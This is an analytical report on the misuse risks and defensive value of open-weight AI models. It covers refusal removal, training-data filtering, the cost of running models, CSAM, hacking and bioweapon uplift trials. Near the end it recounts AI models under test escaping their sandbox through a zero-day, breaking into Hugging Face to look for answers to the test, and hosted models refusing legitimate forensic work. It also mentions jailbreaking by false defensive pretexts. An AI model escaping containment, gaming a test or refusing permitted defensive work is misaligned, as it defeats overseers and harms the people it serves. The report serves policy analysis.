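Extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model never refused these tasks, so refusals had not limited its performance. It failed for reasons that had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

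An attacker can also make up for a weak model by trying again. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results:

Share of challenges solved within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* = *k*ᵅ

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way, so each new attempt adds less. According to the fitted curve, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. An attacker searching a copy of some open-source software for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so against a company's live network would probably attract attention.

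OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available to the public but would not substantially advance them, and it published the weights. The comparison with the open-weight rivals supports this conclusion fairly well, because it probably overestimates what gpt-oss would add. The researchers did not fine-tune the rivals in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models.

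The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because criminals could use o3 only through a service that OpenAI monitored. The test may also have missed the worst case. Most of the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, the hacking exercises included no real zero-days, and the researchers gave the model only simple tools.

Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, because small increases in risk add up over many releases. Other developers may measure neither. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

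### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The remaining option is to remove the relevant documents before training, so that the model never acquires the ability. Users then have no suppressed ability to restore, but the developer has withheld it from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

The main evidence that filtering training data can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. A quick search for suspicious terms flagged documents, which a classifier then checked more closely. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

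The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had added safeguards afterward, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. Three hundred million tokens is about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books. An attacker can reverse unlearning with ten unrelated examples, but would have to collect a large amount of specialist text to reverse this kind of filtering.

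OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. The company had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological datasets. It had not halved the biological data for o4-mini, a closed model with about the same general performance. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, the two also performed about equally well in biology.

The most likely explanation is that halving removes too little, since a fact that appears in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty. Casper and colleagues think results depend on how a developer filters the data, but developers seldom publish how much they removed, so nobody can compare their efforts properly. The evidence so far suggests that removing most of a scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic or a simple behaviour such as offensive language. Casper and colleagues'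 paper takes a favourable view of filtering, but it isn't an independent check on *Deep Ignorance* because several researchers worked on both.

No one has shown that the result in *Deep Ignorance* holds for the largest models either. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models may need more thorough filtering and may be better at inferring missing facts from related ones left in the data.

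A user can also supply the missing knowledge without training the model further. When O'Brien and colleagues put dangerous information into the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. Filtering removes knowledge from a model but not its ability to understand what it reads. Filtering still hinders a novice who doesn't know which documents to look for or trust. It does little against a state weapons programme, which has the documents and scientists who understand them.

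Unlike refusals in published weights, filtering therefore affects weak attackers more than strong ones, even though everyone receives the same file. This advantage would disappear if even one capable group trained the knowledge back in and published the resulting weights. Fewer groups could do this than could remove refusals, because they would need to gather far more specialist material.

Any assessment of filtering also has to count the loss to defenders. In the worked example where states hold back but individuals don't, publication adds about 48,000 units of harm and equips defenders who prevent 10,000. If filtering halved both figures, it would avert about 24,000 units of harm but leave defenders preventing 5,000 fewer. Where every holder does equal harm, the two figures are almost the same, so halving both achieves almost nothing. Filtering is worthwhile when an ability helps attackers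 much more than defenders. That is plausible for the details of making a pathogen, but less so for finding flaws in software, which defenders need to do too.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can work out why a program crashes has some of the skills needed to crash it on purpose, and customers pay for models that program well. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering training data can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive work.

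Moonshot AI removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the new model still gained 48 points, about five sixths of the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal.

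A drop from 90.5% to 81% hinders some attacks more than others. Suppose an operation has ten steps and these scores are the chance of completing each one. If the attacker has a single try at each step, the chance of finishing falls from 37% to 12%. With two independent tries at each step, it falls only from 91% to 69%. The drop would most help protect well-monitored networks, where a failed attempt may expose the intruder. It would do little to protect neglected systems, because an attacker who fails against one can move on to the next.

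Moonshot filtered out hacking material late in the model's development. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. K3 had therefore already learned whatever its original training text contained about hacking. The case shows the limits of filtering this late, and a developer that filtered the original text as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues did might do better.

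Removing the material doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary programming much. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical command-line work, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot remained competitive after removing the material, but the model also kept most of its hacking ability.

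Government testers at the AI Security Institute have since reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither could complete the institute's hardest network. Even after Moonshot's filtering, then, a model that anyone can download showed about as much hacking skill on these tests as one that Anthropic reserves for trusted organisations.

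Kimi K3 provides some evidence on the other side, because it was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. In the tests NIST published, it completed on average 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this weakness to the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude. That would make sense if Moonshot had collected many answers about programming and few about attacks. Hacking ability can evidently lag behind a model's other abilities when its training includes little hacking. But K3.1 Pro made up much of the difference about three months later, after a great deal of further training and despite the filter.

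The gpt-oss test suggests a reason. In 2025 the model failed at hacking mostly because it was bad at long tasks of any kind, and more practice at hacking hardly helped. Developers have since trained their models to plan, use tools and persevere because customers want these skills, and each one also removes an obstacle to hacking. General improvements increase the risk in biology too, since a model that reasons better can do more with what it finds in a search. But making a pathogen also requires specific facts and laboratory know-how that programming doesn't teach, so developers have more they can leave out of the training data.

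### Which attackers developers test for

A test like OpenAI's estimates what one kind of attacker could do, so its result depends on which attacker the developer assumes. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of the twelve leading developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. The examples below show how much these descriptions vary.

| Developer | Attacker in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse | Attacker in hacking |
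|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background; for novel weapons, expert teams with moderate resources | None described |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
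| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | None described | None described |

Only Magic's policy specifies how much time and money its hacker has. Most of the others use words such as "expert" or "well-resourced" without defining them, so testers have to make choices that can decide the result. Zhang asks, for example, whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred. The answer depends on the attacker's time and money, and it matters because gpt-oss needed hundreds of attempts to do well on the hardest challenges.

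Zhang also found that major publishers of open weights such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not said which attackers they worry about, although they can't correct a mistake after release. The survey, a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers only published policies, so it can't show what these companies test in private. Other companies in the survey, including Meta and OpenAI, have published both weights and descriptions of attackers.

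The guide that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, published in November 2026, partly fills this gap. It distinguishes ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional engineering teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Tse and colleagues argue that because publishing the weights makes them available to all four groups at once, a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also think a developer needs to test a model after hostile fine-tuning before publishing its weights.

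These four groups are still vaguer than RAND's classes, because the guide doesn't specify budgets, numbers of people or time limits for them. The guide is a recommendation, so it doesn't show how rigorously Zhipu tests its own models. For GLM-5.3, the company did give vetted security partners access first, then opened a hosted service, and published the weights last. That order lets a developer find problems while it can still fix them.

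OpenAI's policy on biological misuse focuses on novices, but when OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed the attackers were experts with millions of dollars. Both are reasonable, because one person can alter a model and another can use it. A developer should assume that the most capable group willing to share its work will alter the model, and then ask what a novice could do with the result.

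## What criminal groups and individuals can do with published weights

Published weights are usually free to download, but running them takes memory, chips and some skill. These requirements vary widely between models and determine which criminals and individuals can use each one. There is plenty of evidence that such people have used open-weight models to make sexual images, but little evidence of what they have done with them in hacking. The evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments with volunteers.

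### Memory, chips and rent

A model runs at full speed only if all its weights fit in the memory of the accelerators. The number of bytes they take up is:

Memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's own description of its model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about four bits each. The weights therefore take up about 1.4 terabytes. Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each have 1.536 terabytes in total, which looks like enough to hold them.

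In practice, eight Nvidia B200s, with 192 gigabytes of memory each, fall just short of holding Kimi K3. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, measured the download at 1.561 terabytes. This is more than four bits per weight would take, because the four-bit format adds a scaling number for each block of weights and the model has other parts, such as one that processes images. The chips also need room for the text they are working on. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, gives a minimum of 16 B200s. The model barely fits on eight of the larger B300s.

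Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. The cloud company Northflank (2026) noted shortly before the weights came out that Moonshot had published no minimum. A cluster of 64 suits a business with many customers, but an attacker with only a few tasks can manage with far fewer accelerators.

Few individuals own even eight such chips, but they can rent them. In late November 2026, a B200 cost about $9.52 an hour and a B300 about $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, a discount rate that lets the company take the machines back when it needs them. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median price for the newest generation at $5.45 an hour, although that group includes a gaming card, which lowers the median.

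The table shows how long each of RAND's budgets would last if an attacker spent all of it on chips. The last row is for the larger gpt-oss model, whose roughly 120 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes at four bits each.

| Set-up | Cost per hour | $1,000 (OC1) | $10,000 (OC2) | $1 million (OC3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 16 B200s | $152 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 months |
| Kimi K3 on 8 B300s | $87 | 12 hours | 5 days | 16 months |
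| Kimi K3 on 32 discounted H100s | $64 | 16 hours | 6½ days | 21 months |
| gpt-oss on 1 discounted H100 | $2 | 3 weeks | 7 months | 57 years |

An amateur could therefore run a private copy of one of the largest open-weight models for an afternoon, but not for a month. A criminal syndicate could keep one running for as long as most operations last.

Setting the model up takes some skill, but less than its size suggests. The vLLM team released working software on the day Moonshot published the weights, and one command starts it. Hyperstack's engineers downloaded the files to four machines in about 32 minutes, and the model was answering questions eleven minutes after they launched it. They also had to solve problems that a beginner couldn't. For example, the model's structure and the memory on each chip meant that 32 was the only number of H100s that worked. But once someone has solved such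 a problem, others can reuse the solution. Vast.ai's *Kimi K3* describes templates that already let customers of the rental marketplace pick a version, choose the hardware and start.

### Cheap tasks and expensive ones

Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", groups of weights that specialise during training, and it uses only 16 of them for each token. About 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, are used to produce each token. But all the experts must stay in memory, because the next token may use different ones. A cluster therefore costs nearly the same whether its user asks one question an hour or thousands.

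Companies that share a cluster among many customers have an advantage. Anyone may host an open-weight model if its licence allows, and Parasail's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists access at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At these prices, 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $30. A fraudster could generate a million different 200-word messages for about $4,000.

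Hacking with AI agents costs more, because an agent may read and write for hours to complete one task. An amateur can still afford to run a single agent. A thousand agents, each writing 50 tokens per second, would produce 180 million tokens an hour. That output would cost $2,700 at Parasail's price, and the input would cost extra.

Running that many agents privately would take a small data centre. Hyperstack's cluster accepted 49 requests at a time and had memory for about 140,000 tokens across all of them. A thousand agents would need 21 such clusters, or 672 H100s, which would cost about $1,340 an hour. At that price, $1 million would pay for a month and $1,000 for about 45 minutes. Hyperstack had not set up its cluster to serve as many users as possible, so an expert could probably run the agents on fewer chips.

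Many crimes don't need a thousand AI agents. An attacker can hold a hospital's records to ransom after one successful break-in. Large numbers of agents matter more to an attacker who wants to search a lot of software for flaws, or to attack many organisations before they can install a patch.

An attacker who uses a hosting company gives up some privacy, because the company can see the requests. Renting chips to run the model privately is expensive for an attacker with little work to do. In vLLM's tests on 16 B300-generation chips, a single user received up to 370 tokens per second, or about 1.3 million an hour. The hosting company Parasail would charge about $20 for that output, while renting the 16 chips for that hour would cost about $174. Renting would be cheaper only for an attacker with enough work to keep many requests running at once.

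A hosting company can also filter requests and ban customers, but a banned customer can buy the same model from a competitor. A user banned by the only company that offers a closed model has to get back in through a false or stolen account.

### Smaller models and home computers

Someone who runs a model on a home computer leaves no hosting company log or rental bill, but the computer's memory limits the size of the model. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each. Kimi K3's weights would fill 49 of these cards.

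But smaller models keep improving. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one RTX 5090, then priced at under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that in roughly 18 months the same card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models of mid-2026.

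Osman's figure is a practitioner's forecast, and neither estimate measures dangerous abilities. Small models can store fewer facts than large ones, so they may catch up sooner in programming than in specialist biology. But if the trend continues, hardware costs will only delay individuals. Someone who can't afford to run Kimi K3 privately in 2026 may be able to run a similarly capable model at home two or three years later.

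### Does cost keep the largest models from weaker attackers?

In their November 2026 framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

The prices above don't support this claim for ordinary use. Anyone who can pay a hosting company a few dollars can use Kimi K3, and a lone hacker with OC2's budget of $10,000 can rent a private copy for several days. The framework's list of attackers includes ordinary users, who need only ready-made tools.

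The claim is stronger for altering a model. Conventional fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software keeps several extra numbers for each weight while it trains. Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or some 156 B300s, which together cost roughly $1,700 an hour. The work would also need engineers who know how to use them. Cheaper methods train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, but they still need enough memory to hold the model. Few individuals could do this work, but the rest can download a copy that a more capable team has altered. Kimi K3 also hardly needs altering to be used for hacking.

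Resources therefore limit how many people can alter the largest models or run them on a large scale, but hardly limit who can get help from them. In the report's worked example, *u*, the share able to use a published model, was 0.1 for individuals, which gave 9,500 new holders. If cheap hosting raised *u* to 0.5, there would be 49,500. Most of the extra 40,000 would use the model through a hosting company that can monitor them, so they should count for less than people with their own copies. How much less depends on how carefully the companies monitor use, and nothing obliges the publisher's customers to choose a careful company.

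### Sexual images of children and of real adults

Image models are small. One with 12 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. There is also more evidence of individuals committing crimes with image models than with any other kind of model.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that this was a 14% increase over the previous year. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. About 65% of the 2025 videos fell into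 Category A, the charity's most extreme category.

These counts don't identify the model behind each file, but two facts point towards open-weight models. Some offenders fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the victims again. They could hardly do this through a hosted service, because the provider would have the photographs on its own machines. The number of videos also jumped in the year when the IWF says open-source video models became much more widely available.

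The second point rests only on timing, and the counts are a poor measure of how much material exists. The IWF says the video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. If the total of 8,029 includes all 3,443 videos, the number of still images counted fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600 in a year. Offenders may have switched to video, or the analysts may have spent their time differently, so the drop doesn't establish that offenders made a third fewer images. The counts also leave out files that people make and keep at home.

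In a 2025 study, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found about 35,000 publicly downloadable versions of image models, each adapted to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women, and the targets included people with small social media followings as well as celebrities.

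A download doesn't show what someone made with the model, and some users will have made nothing sexual, but many of the descriptions signalled that the models were meant for sexual content. The count also covers only public websites, so it omits versions that people kept to themselves or shared privately. Civitai, which hosted most of the versions in the study, banned models of real people in May 2025. The ban made such models harder to find but didn't remove the copies people already had.

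People can do similar damage with hosted models when the provider allows it. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's Grok made about three million sexualised images of real people in eleven days, according to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. xAI then restricted the image feature for everyone, which nobody can do for an open-weight image model.

Tse and colleagues add that publication makes a model's output harder to identify, which affects fraud as well. Providers of hosted models can put a watermark or other label on everything their models produce, which helps websites and investigators recognise it, but someone who runs the model at home can leave the label out or train it away. For this kind of harm, nearly every argument about publication counts against it, because the hardware is cheap, the task needs no further expertise, and defenders gain little from having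 the same model as the offender.

### Hacking and fraud

Open-weight models have long had some of the knowledge that hackers need. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, cites a test by the American research organisation MITRE in which DeepSeek R1 correctly answered more than 90% of 183 questions on offensive hacking. The questions were multiple-choice, so they tested the model's knowledge, not its ability to carry out an attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since attacked simulated networks about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. However, there are few confirmed cases of criminals using an open-weight model, and several of the best-known examples turn out not to be such cases.

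The clearest working attack has been linked to a state. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that was emailed to Ukrainian officials. Once on a victim's computer, the malware used a version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen to write the commands it would run next. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used the model through Hugging Face instead of running it themselves, so a company could in principle have seen the requests and cut them off. The commands were simple enough that the attackers had little need of a model, which suggests they were experimenting.

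A month later the security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. It used the smaller gpt-oss model, which fits on a good home computer, and needed no outside service. Researchers at New York University then said that PromptLock was their own prototype, which they had uploaded to a malware-scanning site while testing it. It had no victims. The prototype shows that malware can work with a small local model, but not that criminals had adopted the method.

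Criminals also sell models to one another, but their advertisements are poor evidence of what those models run on. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox, a hacking model that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and supposedly ran on private infrastructure. Google's threat researchers reported in February 2026 that it relied on several existing AI products, including Google's Gemini. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two tools sold under the name WormGPT. One used Mistral's open-weight Mixtral, and the other was a wrapper around xAI's hosted Grok. Counting every advertised "uncensored" hacking model as open-weight misuse would therefore exaggerate the problem. The sellers' claims do show that customers want models that no provider can monitor.

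The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how often criminals use open-weight models, because no provider has a log of what a model does on someone's own machine. Anthropic could describe its customers' attacks in detail because their requests had passed through its computers. Investigators could identify the models in LameHug and PromptLock only because the malware called a model while running, so its file contained the instructions for the model. Criminals probably more often use a local model to write malware and then send only the finished program, which leaves investigators no such evidence.

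Some invented numbers show how misleading the public record could be. Suppose that 8,320 people misused local models in a year. Anthropic would have had that many offenders if its bans had caught only a tenth of them. If investigators identified the model in one case in a thousand, the record would contain about eight cases. It would also contain eight if only 100 people had misused local models and investigators had identified the model in eight of those cases.

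De Gregorio expects open-weight models to let beginners attempt attacks beyond their skill and to help established gangs work faster and target more victims. Police and security companies would see both effects as a rise in crime but would have no simple way to tell how much of it came from published weights.

Fraud is even harder to trace. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or serious it is. Someone who is fooled by a cloned voice can't tell which model made it. Most fraud also takes little computing power, so small models are good enough. A criminal who already has a gaming computer can write and translate messages at almost no cost, with no provider to notice thousands of similar requests. The added risk from published weights is still uncertain, because hosted models also write good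 emails, and a filter is unlikely to flag one that asks for payment of an invoice.

### Biological weapons

There is no public record of anyone using an open-weight model to make a biological weapon, so researchers study volunteers. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to a group that may use AI models or one that may not, then compare how well the groups perform. Zhang lists these trials, automated tests and probing by experts as the three main ways to judge whether a model could help with these weapons.

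In a trial published in March 2026 by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations, novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity as novices with only internet search. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices could have got more help than they did.

The trial used mainly closed models, but about nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards. This result weakens the case for restriction as much as it strengthens it, because if novices can get the same answers from a closed model, publishing the weights of a similar one adds less risk. A company hosting a closed model could still notice a suspicious series of questions and end the conversation, which volunteers in a trial have no reason to fear.

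All the tasks were written ones, and a person who can describe a procedure may be unable to carry it out. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using harmless materials. Of the novices who could use models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to show a difference in either direction. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

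The difference between the two results matters a great deal to the argument for restriction. If a model multiplies the chance of success by *r*, then *h*, the extra harm per holder in the worked example, is proportional to *r* − 1. This factor is 3 when *r* is 4 and 0.4 when *r* is 1.4, so *h* is 7.5 times smaller in the second case. In the case where states hold back and individuals don't, individuals account for 47,500 of the roughly 48,000 units that publication adds. If the 47,500 is based on a fourfold effect, a 1.4-fold effect would reduce it to about 6,300.

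Neither ratio is a reliable forecast. Active Site's volunteers used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than the best open-weight models of late 2026. Better advice may also help more with some steps than with others, and a weapon requires all of them. Volunteers have limited time and no intention of hurting anyone, while a determined person might work for a year, hire help, or already have some training. Trials of novices provide little evidence about people with training, because an expert-level adviser could help them more or less than it helps beginners.

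Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on such safeguards, because users can remove them.

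The need for computing power does little to stop an individual, since the $30 worth of hosted answers mentioned above would fill several long books. The main obstacles are laboratory skill, equipment, materials and the risk of discovery. A model can help with laboratory skill by explaining what went wrong, as an experienced colleague would, but it can't supply equipment or materials or remove the risk of discovery.

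### Terrorist groups

Terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and easily obtained weapons to sophisticated new ones. A small model on a laptop and an account with a hosting company both meet all three criteria, while a private cluster of B300 GPUs meets none of them.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. It predicts that the effects will probably be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Models can write, translate and illustrate propaganda cheaply for many audiences. These tasks need so little computing power that restricting the largest models would hardly affect them.

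Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, base their assessment on how the Islamic State and similar groups adopted earlier technologies. This approach helps avoid assuming that terrorists will do everything a model makes possible. But past adoption is a weak guide to unprecedented events, and they name two problems that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook: rare attacks that nobody foresees and the availability of open-source models.

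Zhang's six attributes help explain why a capable model might not be enough for such an attack. They are technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can add to the first two and save time, but it doesn't give a group a laboratory, loyal members or a safe place to work. A group that has these but lacks a specialist would gain more from a published model than a lone extremist who lacks everything. Such groups are fewer than lone extremists, but each could do far more harm, so an average value of *h* for "criminal groups" or "individuals" hides the cases that matter most.

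*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, starts from the premise that such an attack has already happened and works backwards to its causes. It examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Distributors matter for open-weight models because a website that hosts altered versions can make a dangerous model easier to find long after its developer has lost control of it.

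The paper sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major attack may occur. Later events could prove the predictions wrong, which makes them easier to check than a general warning, but they are still forecasts of an attack that had not happened when the paper was published. Testing them may still be difficult. If the attackers ran a model on their own machines, investigators would have to recover those machines to find out which model they had used and how much it had helped.

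## What defenders lose when weights are withheld

Security teams, scientists and companies with confidential records download weights too, so a developer that withholds a model has to count what they lose. In the worked example, publication equipped 10,000 more defenders, assuming that a fifth of all defenders already had adequate access to the closed model. An intrusion in July 2026 showed that a customer account may not provide adequate access.

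### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks built from real flaws in widely used software. A model passes a task by turning a reported flaw into a working attack, as Willison explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and switched off the filters that customers face to find out the most the models could do.

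The test machines had no direct connection to the internet and could fetch software packages only through an internal server running Artifactory. OpenAI (2026) found that the models had discovered a zero-day vulnerability in Artifactory and used it to leave the test environment. The models then moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and went looking for them.

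The models got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset. The company processes the datasets people upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on its machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). From there the models collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and most of its 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

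Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alarms, detected the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, staff had to analyse records full of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu had released the month before, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company disclosed the incident on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the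 models were its own.

### What the investigators needed

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story because its business depends on open models. But the refusals were deliberate. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model and that OpenAI designed protections in GPT-5.6 Sol to block such work. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, which the technology company WWT wrote to advise its clients, says that some attackers now plant text in their malware to trigger refusals.

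Suppose refusals left only 10% of defenders with adequate access, instead of the 20% in the worked example. Publication would then equip an additional 15,000 defenders, up from 10,000. If each prevented one unit of harm, they would prevent 15,000 units in total. That is more than the 10,094 units publication adds when every holder does equal harm, but less than the 48,081 it adds when states hold back and individuals don't.

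The case is weaker evidence that defenders need the most capable models. Press coverage cited in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) put GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it was probably weaker than the models whose traces the investigators were studying. Hugging Face needed a competent model that would not refuse the work, and one was already public. Hugging Face's disclosure does not estimate how much time it lost to the refusals.

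Safeguards on a hosted service were the obstacle, and a provider can relax those for a particular customer without publishing the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax them for approved defenders, allowing tasks such as taking malware apart. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion. If the investigators had been approved in advance, they could probably have analysed most of the records on a hosted model.

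But getting approval can take much longer than an attack. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, and Anthropic then extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted four days. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security chiefs, argued on the website of the training organisation SANS that the fallback has to be a tested model rather than an exception process.

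A defender can also lose hosted access through no fault of its own. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the US government to reverse its June decision to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Analyzing an attack with a hosted model also sends the evidence to another company. Hugging Face's records referred to stolen credentials, and it kept those records on its own machines by using GLM-5.2. If it had used one of OpenAI's hosted models, it would have unknowingly sent the records to the company whose models had carried out the attack.

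Running a model in-house also takes preparation. Hugging Face had the chips and engineers to change models mid-investigation. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, urges corporate security teams to set up an in-house model in advance, but a small clinic is unlikely to do this. A security firm with both vetted access and its own fallback model would serve the clinic better.

Hackers, like the investigators, could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission. Three weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described forums where hackers exchanged ways around the model's safeguards. Sometimes they only had to tell it that they wanted to protect their company.

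### The letter of 24 July

Eight days after the disclosure, 25 companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter on Nvidia's website. Microsoft organised the letter, which later had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition would make security worse.

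Their first reason is that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. The Hugging Face case supports this only in part, since a weaker model was enough for the investigation. Simulation requires a stronger model, because a company that wants to know whether its network would withstand the best attackers has to test it with a model that attacks about as well as they do. Vetted access can provide such a model, but only to organisations the provider knows and trusts.

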